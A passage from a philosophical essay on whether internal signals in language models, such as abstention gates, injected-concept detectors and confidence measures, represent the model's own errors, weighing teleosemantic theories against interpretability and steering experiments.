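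A small set of attention heads (units that carry information between positions) influenced whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two later heads influenced which position it named. The researchers gave the first set values from an injection at one position and gave the later heads values from an injection at a different position. The models named the position used for the later heads on about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position used for the first set on 3 to 5 per cent.

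Two of their controls are relevant to the sceptics' case. Writing the concept word into the text instead of injecting it left accuracy low, so an out-of-place word was not enough. Injecting random vectors of the same length left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just measuring length. But random vectors also alter activations, so a signal that meant "my activations were altered" should respond to them. By the first of the three marks, then, the signal isn't about alteration as such. "A concept is active here that the text doesn't account for" fits the results better, and unlike the norm detector's message, it depends on what an activation represents.

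Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. On Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends internally on the change and does not merely translate it into words. That is a reasonable use of the word "introspection", but it leaves open what the signal behind the report represents.

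Consumer theories struggle to say what the injection-detection signal is about, because the experiments examine only its use in answering a researcher's question. Lindsey points out that models don't encounter injected concepts in training or ordinary use, so these heads and features can't have a history of successfully detecting injections. In Macar and colleagues' tests on another open model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training that compares better responses with worse ones, and it didn't require any particular subject matter in the training data. If that training kept the circuit because it did something useful, such as detecting a thought that didn't fit the conversation, the signal would be about whatever made that useful, and the circuit's response to injected vectors would be a side effect.

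## Whether training gives a circuit a function

The circuits that detect injected concepts were hard to interpret because it isn't clear what training kept them for, if anything. The abstention gate avoided this problem only because we assumed that training kept it because it raised the score, and that this gave it a function. If that assumption is false, the gate's signal may not be about wrong answers on either Millikan's theory or Shea's, even if the gate reliably blocks them.

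### Selection without a population

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) defends the assumption that training can give a circuit a function. Training scores a model's outputs with a loss, a number that is higher when the outputs are worse. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Goldstein and Levinstein call this artificial selection, and hold that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. They consider the crucial difference from natural selection to be that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent's changes are directed. They don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics (the family of theories that explain content by function), because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal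 ways of pursuing it.

Another, seemingly more serious difference is that evolution works on many organisms that reproduce, while gradient descent typically adjusts one set of weights. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. It needs features that vary, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity for each change to build on earlier ones. Arthur's example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels for every guess, at one guess per second, would take about 10^25 years to find a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it doesn't reproduce. Arthur counts gradient descent as selection of this kind because weights far from their best values change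 quickly and weights close to them change slowly. Arthur rejects the objection that these changes are directed, since the same is true of selective breeding.

Persisting through training is not enough to give a circuit a function, however. A weight that affects nothing has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged indefinitely, yet it has no function. Discussing Shea in *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, Hartog (2026) suggests a better requirement, that a stabilising process sets a standard of performance only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences.

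The abstention gate can meet that requirement. Let g be the probability that it withholds the answer when its signal fires. Under the same scoring as before, the expected score is −2(1 − g) if the prepared answer is wrong and 1 − g if it is right. Increasing g therefore gains two points per unit in the first case and loses one in the second. With a step size of 0.01, each wrong answer raises g by 0.02 and each right answer lowers it by 0.01. If g starts at 0.2, the 40 obscure questions (30 wrong, 10 right) bring it to 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the gate fired for the 60 familiar questions (15 wrong, 45 right), g would fall by 0.15. Training therefore strengthens the gate when withholding answers saves more points than it loses.

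If the connections that produce the signal and those that respond to it all have zero strength, a small change to either set alone makes no difference to the score, so gradient descent changes neither. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a network's random initial weights as the variation that gradient descent selects from, amplifying patterns that reduce error and diminishing others. On this view, a weak gate exists by chance and already improves the score slightly before training strengthens it.

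### Whether this is enough for Millikan and Shea

In her 1984 book, Millikan says roughly that a part has a function if it was copied from earlier parts and exists partly because of an effect those parts had. It is more natural to apply this to the acts of withholding than to the gate. Each act is a separate event, and those that save points make further ones more likely. A single rat's lever presses multiply in the same way when they bring food, and Millikan accepts that trial-and-error learning can produce functions. One could instead treat each update as copying the old gate into a slightly different new one, but this stretches the word "copy", since a table that lasts overnight would then be a copy of itself.

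This fits reinforcement learning well, since the model produces whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It fits next-word prediction less well, because the algorithm calculates how changes to the weights would have altered the probability of the word that actually came next, rather than having the model try out words and keeping those that succeed. Still, the weights were already contributing to that probability, so their past effects help explain why training kept them.

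Someone who finds this too loose can appeal to the people who built the training process. They built it to produce networks that perform well, and on Millikan's theory the products of such a device can take their functions from the device. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, traces the chain further back: gradient descent optimised the model, a human optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the human. According to the post, a theory of meaning doesn't have to require such a chain. But a function that comes from the builders' purposes is unspecific. The gate's function would be to help lower the loss, and we would still need to explain how it did so before we could say what its signal means.

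This is less of a problem for Shea's theory, because it doesn't require copying and explicitly allows for learning from feedback. Landau and Keren regard this as an advantage, since a theory that based content only on evolutionary history would be hard to apply to language models.

None of this shows that a particular circuit has a function. Arthur warns that an adaptive explanation can be wrong even where selection operates, because complex machinery sometimes arises through neutral change. A researcher with access to a training run could test for a function by weakening a gate halfway through and continuing training. If training rebuilt the gate, that would be good evidence that its effects had been keeping it in place, since a harmless by-product would probably stay weak.

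### What next-word prediction selects for

The main challenge to the assumption is that training may select a state for some reason other than the information it carries. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have difficulty meeting teleosemantics' selection-history criterion. Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of that criterion, given in a blog post about their own work, is that evolution, learning or training must have selected a state because carrying information about a thing helped the system to persist or reproduce. A gate could therefore have a function without representing errors, if training did not select it for its connection with errors.

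Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples or judgments. The ICML paper concludes that the activation vectors and features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together. It also concludes that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs, and that they don't represent the world the text describes at either stage.

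Patrick Butlin raised a related worry about pre-training in 2021, though he has since modified his position. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports it as the claim that prediction concerns only the probabilistic relations between words. Grindrod agrees, and imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on it would plausibly predict its texts well, so successful prediction doesn't require any connection with a world. The example shows less than it seems to, because functions depend on what explained success in the actual training history, and real text has regularities that exist because people were describing painters and towns.

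A stronger argument for the ICML paper's conclusion comes from Millikan's own recipe. Suppose a biographer writes that a painter was born in Lyon, and the model succeeds by predicting "Lyon". The painter's birthplace explains this success only because it led the biographer to write the word. Had the biographer made a mistake, predicting the mistake would have lowered the loss just as well. The least detailed explanation therefore includes the text but not the birthplace. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar result about simpler systems that assign vectors to words. Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for producing such vectors, and argues that the vectors are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

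Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that the immediate function of a language model is to predict tokens, but think it can also acquire further functions that involve the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them all. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook.

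Both papers cite Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a board. Probes recovered the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So the model uses these states, and training probably kept them because they tracked the board. But the list of moves determines the position on the board, so the position is also a fact about the text. The words of a biography don't determine a painter's birthplace in this way, because the biography can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that games are a special case, and they make the claim about pre-training only tentatively.

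### Whether fine-tuning adds the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about fine-tuning. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. In their view, this selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because success now depends on whether an answer matches the facts.

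Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states have content, when pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, and that many simple organisms have contentful states. The reply seems right, and it is especially strong for abstention, because fine-tuning could add little to a model's overall ability and still be the reason it declines to answer.

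The ICML paper's alternative is harder to dismiss. A judge who wrongly believes that the painter was born in Lyon will prefer "Lyon" to the correct answer, so the reward follows the judge's belief rather than the fact when the two differ. Cojocariu (2026) similarly complains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that a language model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Perhaps we should say that fine-tuned states represent what judges believe, by the same reasoning that removed the birthplace from the explanation of successful prediction.

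But that reasoning may also lead to false conclusions. A child learning the word "dog" gets approval when a parent believes there is a dog, and nobody concludes that the child's concept represents parental beliefs. One possible reply is that the child also meets dogs, which can bite or run away whatever the parent thinks. A text-only model trained on judges' preferences has no such independent check. Some training does provide one, such as when a program runs the model's code or checks its proof, because the reward then doesn't depend on whether a judge believes the answer on that occasion. The ICML paper's conclusion is therefore most plausible for factual questions like the one about the painter.

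### What training rewards when a model abstains

For abstention, it matters whether the reward depends on what the model itself would have answered, and in pre-training it doesn't. If 30 per cent of writers in some setting reply "I don't know" when asked where the painter was born, the model minimises its loss by giving that reply a probability of 30 per cent, even if it has learned the birthplace perfectly. A signal that pre-training kept for predicting such replies would be about the writer's doubt.

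Later training can leave this unchanged or reverse it. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce given responses to instructions. If someone has written "I don't know" as the response to the question about the painter, every model tuned on that example is trained to give that response, including one that would have answered correctly. Reinforcement learning can instead check the model's own answers and penalise errors, as in our scoring scheme, so the same question may push two models in opposite directions, depending on how each answers.

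| Training | When "I don't know" succeeds | Depends on the model's own answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting existing text | The writer expressed doubt | No |
| Imitating written refusals | The author of the example declined | No |
| Scoring the model's own answers | The model would have been wrong | Yes |

Preference tuning is an intermediate case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained further to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. People who see "Lyon" beside "I don't know" might prefer the second because they think "Lyon" is wrong, or simply because they like modest replies to difficult questions. Their preference depends on the answer the model gave only in the first case. So a company's statement that it trained for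 honesty isn't enough to establish what an abstention circuit is for.

The training history would matter even if we understood the circuit completely. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two models could have the same internal states and yet differ in which of those states have content, because only one model acquired them through preference tuning. Likewise, identical gates could signal "this writer would express doubt" in a model trained only on text and "this answer is wrong" in a model trained on its own errors. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, has long made some philosophers doubt that history can matter this much. Anyone who shares this doubt has a reason to reject or amend both theories.

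Training can also give an old signal a new use. Suppose pre-training produces a signal that a text's writer is doubtful, and later training connects it to a mechanism that withholds the model's own answers. The signal's original function explains why it first appeared. But if later training would have removed or changed the signal had it not caught errors, then catching errors helps explain why it is still there. On both theories, that is a reason to say it now represents errors. The case is much weaker if later training merely left the signal untouched.

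### When the thing represented is inside the model

The objection that models lack contact with the world may be weaker here, because the answer being prepared is inside the model. This is an inference from the consumer-based theories, not an argument taken from the literature above. Later layers read the state that favours "Lyon" without a biographer or a judge in between. Even pre-training could select a signal because it tracks that state's reliability.

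Suppose that earlier layers give "Lyon" a probability of 90 per cent and split the rest equally among nine other towns. In such cases, "Lyon" is the next word only 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise each of the other towns is equally likely. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that comes next, averages 3.40. If a warning signal makes later layers lower "Lyon" to 25 per cent and spread the rest equally over the other towns, the average falls to 2.21. Pre-training would reward such a signal because it corrects the model's overconfident prediction. The signal's consumer revises that prediction, so the signal resembles the dopamine signal more closely than a gate that only withholds an answer does.

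The world still matters to what "wrong" means. After pre-training alone, the signal would be judged against the text, so it would mean that "Lyon" is less likely to come next than the earlier layers predict. On the ICML paper's view of fine-tuning, it would be judged against human belief, and a warning would mean that people would reject the answer. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, it can be judged against the facts. On each view, whether the signal is correct depends on what the model is about to say, so it could be a metarepresentation whichever view is right. The first-order reading, "not Lyon", also remains possible.

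### A rule that appears only in the prompt

A user can also write "abstain if you are less than 70 per cent confident" in a prompt. The weights don't change, and training may never have included that rule, so there may be no history of success with it to give anything a function. Millikan's notion of a derived function covers such cases. Her 1984 book uses the example of a chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism for matching whatever the animal sits on. If it sits on a surface that no chameleon has met before, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that surface, although no earlier pattern was like it. The pattern's function derives from the mechanism's general function and the particular surface.

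Instruction tuning plausibly gives a model a mechanism whose general function is to do what the prompt asks. If the prompt says to withhold answers when confidence is below 70 per cent, the temporary arrangement the mechanism sets up has the derived function of doing that. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when a prompt contains worked examples, a model may in effect run a small optimisation as it processes them, which would select activation patterns. A prompt that only states a rule gives the model no examples to optimise against, but the arrangement still has its derived function, because derived functions do not require new selection.

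The user's rule also makes a probability the standard for answering. The gate had no such standard, so its signal was hard to read as a report on the chance of being right. The user's standard can conflict with the training score. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses two, an answer that is 68 per cent likely to be right is worth 3 × 0.68 − 2 = 0.04 points on average. A mechanism trained on the score should therefore give that answer, but the user's rule requires withholding it.

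A derived function sets a standard, but doesn't guarantee that the model has the means to meet it. Suppose the only signal available to the mechanism is one that training kept because it helped recognise obscure subjects. The model may then abstain on much the same questions as a model that follows the rule. But the part that produces the signal doesn't have the function of indicating confidence, and an instruction to the part that uses the signal doesn't give the producing part that function. Experiments that vary the instructed threshold can help show which signal a model uses.

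## Whether abstention tracks the model's likely error or the question's difficulty

A model told to abstain below 70 per cent confidence may respond to its chance of being wrong, or only to how hard the question looks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models instructions of this kind. They also let the models abstain freely, and steered one of them. They conclude that language models use internal confidence signals to decide whether to answer. Their evidence for this is good, but it leaves open whether those signals are about the model's own answer.

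### The four phases

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and gave each one right option and three wrong ones. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options include Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and dropped a Llama model that abstained on only 4 per cent of questions. The experiment had four phases:

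1. The model had to choose one of the four options.
2. A fifth option let it abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma towards higher or lower confidence while it answered with the fifth option available.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways, both based on the first phase, when the model could not abstain. Calibrated confidence is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, rescaled so that, for example, about 70 per cent of answers with a confidence of 70 per cent are right. Verbal confidence is the model's rating of how likely its answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers collected these ratings in a separate run, in which they showed the model its own answer.

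GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6 per cent. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each possible predictor of abstention and compared them by AIC, which is lower for a better fit and includes a penalty for extra parameters. Calibrated confidence predicted abstention best, with an AIC of 1227.4, followed by question difficulty (1346.6), the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia (1365.6) and features of the question's wording (1368.2). Difficulty added little once confidence was included (p = 0.053).

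A ten-point rise in confidence lowered GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77 per cent confidence. The published coefficients reproduce that threshold for the statistical model with all the predictors, but imply 56 per cent for the one with confidence alone. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three language models, with thresholds of 38 per cent for Gemma, 68 for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek.

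### How many errors abstention caught

A signal can predict abstention well without predicting errors well. In the published counts, GPT-4o gave 36.3 wrong answers per 100 questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it gave 13.4 and abstained on 56.6. If it would otherwise have done as well as when it had to answer, abstaining prevented 22.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, so roughly 40 per cent of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. If it had abstained at random, the figure would have been 36 per cent.

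| Model | Abstained (%) | Wrong when forced to answer (%) | Wrong among answers given (%) | Wrong among answers withheld, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2 | 44.9 | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

(For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues report slightly fewer errors among the answers given than their own counts imply.)

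All four models therefore withheld wrong answers more often than chance, but not by much. By comparison, the invented abstention gate caught an error 75 per cent of the times it fired. One reason the models did not do better is that confidence separates right from wrong answers only moderately well. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, GPT-4o's calibrated confidence is higher for the right one 75 per cent of the time and Gemma's 63 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

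On Millikan's theory, a signal can mean "this answer is wrong" even if it is often mistaken. But when the signal correlates this weakly with errors, it is harder to rule out that the models were responding to something else associated with errors, such as the question's difficulty.

### Difficulty as a control

The difficulty score was GPT-4o's own accuracy on each question over 20 runs, with the options in a different order each time. For GPT-4o, then, the score measures the model's average reliability on that question, not a property of the question that is independent of the model. The comparison was therefore between this average and GPT-4o's confidence on one occasion.

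Confidence predicted abstention clearly better than the difficulty score did, which suggests that GPT-4o's abstentions depended on how it processed the question on that occasion. For example, if GPT-4o favours whichever option comes first, its confidence will vary with the order of the options even though the question is equally hard. But the difficulty score is noisy. For a question that GPT-4o gets right half the time, accuracy over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Noise in a control shifts some of its apparent effect onto variables correlated with it, so part of the effect attributed to confidence may be due to difficulty.

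The difficulty scores for the other three models also came from GPT-4o's accuracy, which is only a loose guide to what they find hard. The researchers computed a separate score for Gemma, and its correlation with GPT-4o's was just 0.44. Difficulty still predicted Gemma's abstentions after controlling for confidence, both when it abstained freely and under instructed thresholds. The same was true of DeepSeek under instructed thresholds. The coefficients imply that, at the same level of confidence, the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain differs between the hardest and easiest questions by about 13 points for Gemma and about 32 for DeepSeek. For these two models, the question seems to affect abstention in a way that calibrated confidence doesn't capture.

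None of the controls directly measured how familiar a model was with the people in the question, although researchers have found features in language models that respond to familiar names. The Wikipedia measure came closest. It made no reliable difference to GPT-4o's free abstentions, but under instructed thresholds its effect was about four times that of difficulty and a fifth that of confidence.

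Activations gave better evidence against the difficulty reading. In Gemma, the researchers could predict both kinds of confidence from activations just before the answer, but not from activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared. If Gemma's confidence depended mainly on the obscurity of the subject, the earlier activations should have predicted it too. Those earlier activations did weakly predict which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for confidence, so abstention seems to depend partly on the question alone.

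### Other models as a control

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare models on the same questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This suggests that predicting correctness depends on knowing a lot about the questions, and that a model has little special information about its own errors.

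Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that agreement between models complicates such comparisons. Pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. A probe that predicts Gemma's errors can therefore predict Llama's quite well without any information about Llama. Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations did little or no better than probes on another model's.

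They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Both models answered the same questions, so general difficulty can't explain why only one was right. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5 per cent, for all three models and all three datasets. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact. The probes had no such advantage in mathematics.

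So a model's activations contain some information about its own likely errors on questions like the one about the painter, beyond how hard the question is in general. But a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it abstains. The four models in the abstention experiment all faced the same 1,000 questions, so it should be possible to check whether Qwen was more likely than GPT-4o to decline the questions that GPT-4o got right and Qwen got wrong. If abstention tracks only general difficulty, both should decline these about equally often, apart from any difference in their overall caution.

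### What the steering changed

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from Gemma's activations in the second phase, at the last token before its answer. They took the difference between the average activations on 25 questions where the probability of the best real option far exceeded that of abstaining and on 25 where the gap was small. They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of these without steering, 66.5 per cent when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

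This is strong evidence that something along that direction influences abstention, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer. The two groups also differed in the average probability of the abstention option, which was 12 per cent in one and 27 per cent in the other, so the vector may simply encode the decision to answer. The researchers sensibly chose second-phase activations because steering vectors should come from the context in which they are applied, but a vector from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would have avoided this problem.

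The direction also can't have come from a contrast between right and wrong answers, since the 50 questions were deliberately ones Gemma had answered correctly, to separate confidence from performance. Steering didn't make Gemma much better at choosing what to withhold. Gemma answered 59.5 more questions in every 100 at the highest setting than at the lowest, and got about half of these additional questions right. Assuming that steering didn't change its answers, it got 59 per cent right among the questions it answered at both settings.

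The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the best real option, and 26.2 per cent to a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. The share attributed to the probability shift rose to 70.5 per cent when they controlled for Gemma's own difficulty score.

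However, Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best real one. The first intermediate variable is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. Because this gap determines whether Gemma abstains, finding that most of the effect passed through it doesn't explain why abstention changed or show that steering acted on a separate signal that monitors the answer. Steering could have made the real options stronger, or the abstention option weaker.

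### A contest between options

A very simple system could produce all the results so far without monitoring anything. Suppose the model scores each option and picks the highest. The invitation to abstain gives the fifth option, abstaining, a score of 2. On one question the four answers score 3, 1, 1 and 0, so the model answers. On another they score 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, so it abstains.

The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Without the fifth option, this gives the leading option 76 per cent on the first question and 41 per cent on the second. Confidence in the first phase would therefore predict abstention in the second. Steering that raised the real options' scores would make the model answer more often, and an instruction to be more careful would make it abstain more often by raising the fifth option's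 score. The real options' scores could all be first-order, each measuring the evidence that a particular person won the award. This is close to Carruthers's explanation of the monkey that skips difficult displays.

A consumer theorist could still find a metarepresentation here. If training set the fifth option's score so that it wins when the leading answer is usually wrong, then abstaining in response to a low leading score succeeds because that answer is wrong. But the experiment would then give no evidence of a separate signal about the answer, which is what made the comparison with dopamine attractive.

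Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before its first-phase answer helped predict whether it would abstain in the second phase, even after they controlled for both kinds of confidence, the probabilities of all four options, difficulty and the question's wording. They leave the nature of this extra information open. It could come from a monitor, but a simpler possibility is that the activations carry information about how high the options' scores are. Scores of 1, −1, −1 and −2 give the same four probabilities as 3, 1, 1 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. But if abstention is a fifth option with a score of 2, it wins in the first case and loses in the second.

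They also trained a probe to predict whether Gemma's answer was right, and found that its output didn't help predict abstention beyond the two confidence measures. That counts slightly against the view that abstention tracks the model's likely error. But the probe was only a little better than chance at detecting right answers, so it could easily have missed a signal that Gemma uses.

The researchers describe the decision in two stages. The model forms a level of confidence, then compares it with a threshold. They present this as an account of what the model computes, "without making claims about the specific neural or algorithmic implementation". The contest is one possible implementation.

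### Instructed thresholds

In the last phase, the prompt told the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be correct, and to abstain if that likelihood was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its first-phase confidence remained a strong predictor of abstention throughout, with about the same influence as the threshold and roughly 20 times that of difficulty. GPT-4o therefore seems to have used much the same information under each instruction and changed only how much confidence it required. This is some reason to distinguish what the signal describes from the command to abstain.

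But the models did not apply the stated thresholds accurately. At a confidence of 80 per cent, a model that followed the instruction would answer whenever the threshold was below 80. According to the fitted curves, at that confidence GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 46 per cent, Gemma when it was 54, Qwen 67 and DeepSeek 76. DeepSeek came closest, but its behaviour changed so gradually with the threshold that it would still abstain about one time in five at a threshold of 21 per cent. The original wording had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100 per cent.

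These errors make it less plausible that the models compared an estimate of their own reliability with the number in the prompt. The results would fit about as well if answering and abstaining were competing options and higher numbers simply strengthened abstaining. The models may still have had a signal about their own reliability, since a person with a good sense of confidence can also be bad at turning it into percentages.

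What abstaining means also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the second phase, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the model to choose the fifth option if it didn't see a clearly correct answer. Every question did have a correct option, so choosing the fifth might have expressed a false claim about the question, that none of the options was right. The prompt in the last phase asked about the model's own answer, so the results from that phase are better evidence for the error reading. It would be easy to repeat the free-abstention test with a prompt that says every question has a correct option.

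### Confidence in words

Verbal confidence is harder to explain as the result of competition between options, because the model produces it in a separate run, with its answer as input. In all four models, verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence and the other variables. It correlated only moderately with calibrated confidence, at 0.32 to 0.43, and was worse at predicting whether an answer was right. In Gemma, it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 53 per cent of the time.

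The researchers interpret this with a distinction from neuroscience. Confidence is first-order if it comes from the same signal as the choice, and second-order if it comes from a partly independent evaluation. These terms describe the source of confidence rather than its content, so even a first-order signal could be about the answer. The researchers suggest that a second-order evaluation contributes to abstention, but acknowledge that their results don't establish this.

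Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the source of these reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to state its confidence. They found that the model gathers information about the answer at the line break, before it has read the request, and retrieves it later:

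- Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, but steering at the next token did not.
- When they hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, restoring the original activation at the line break recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence.
- When they moved that activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
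- When they stopped the final position from reading the question and answer directly, this had no more effect than a control.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10 per cent of the variation in verbal confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. So verbal confidence reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer.

This makes it more puzzling that verbal confidence predicted abstention. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the abstention experiment steered Gemma, had no effect on verbal confidence. And a model that abstains doesn't answer, so the state that forms after an answer can't have caused it to abstain. Verbal confidence and abstention must both depend on something earlier, such as how well the options fit the question. That shared cause could involve an evaluation of the prepared answer, but it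 doesn't have to.

### Judging a written answer

*CALIBER* (2026) formally defines confidence before answering as the probability that the model will solve a problem, given only the prompt. It defines confidence after answering as the probability that a particular answer is correct, given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model would say "Lyon" on 60 per cent of runs and "Dijon", the right answer, on 40 per cent. Before it answers, the correct confidence is 40 per cent, which is the model's reliability on this question. Afterwards, the correct confidence is 0 per cent if it said "Lyon" and 100 per cent if it said "Dijon". *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes are better calibrated when they use activations from after a solution rather than before it, so information about the particular answer seems to help.

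Researchers can test whether confidence depends on the answer by changing the answer and keeping the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on two small models, in which wrong answers in the conversation were replaced with correct ones before the model was asked for a confidence score. If the score reflected only the question's difficulty, it would have stayed the same. It did for some questions, but it rose for others and fell sharply for the rest, even though the answer was now right. Where the score changed, confidence depended on the answer, but it often moved the wrong way. It may have tracked how plausible the model found the answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right when the model has learned something false.

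In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to check its own answers to trivia questions. It accepted 98 per cent of the right answers but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability Gemma had given to a wrong answer's tokens did not predict whether it would reject that answer, whereas its verbal confidence predicted this fairly well. Gemma more easily detected wrong answers that it hadn't given itself, especially implausible ones.

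These results favour the error reading over the difficulty reading, but only for confidence after an answer. By then the answer is part of the text, and judging it is much like judging someone else's claim. Kumaran and colleagues note that the activation at the line break is identical whether the model generated the answer or the researchers put it in the prompt. The signal may be correct or incorrect depending on what the answer says, as Shea's criterion requires, but nothing about it is specific to answers the model produced itself. A signal that makes a model abstain before it has written anything can't be a judgement of an answer already in the text. This makes it a better candidate for a signal about the model's own processing, although the model's likely error is also hardest to separate from the question's difficulty at that stage.

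A later experiment suggests a third reading, that confidence reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested newer models that first answered and later decided whether to abstain. A probe of Gemma 4's activations just after the answer scored 0.94 at distinguishing later abstentions from non-abstentions, but only 0.66 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering a component linked to verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so here, unlike in the four-phase experiment, a state that follows the answer influences the decision.

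This doesn't show that the state is about commitment rather than error. A signal that causes a decision will normally predict the decision better than the facts the decision depends on. A fire alarm predicts an evacuation better than it predicts a fire, but it still means that there is a fire. On Millikan's view, the state could have both contents, "this answer is wrong" and "abstain". To support the first content in cases where the model abstains before answering, researchers would have to change the answer the model is preparing while keeping the question and options the same, and none of these experiments did that.

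## Whether circuits that refuse, hedge or revise correct an earlier state

The experiments on confidence show that some internal signal influences whether a model abstains, but they don't show which parts of the network produce the signal or what the receiving parts do with it. Researchers have traced more of the circuit for one kind of abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question about someone it doesn't recognise.

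### Refusal as the default

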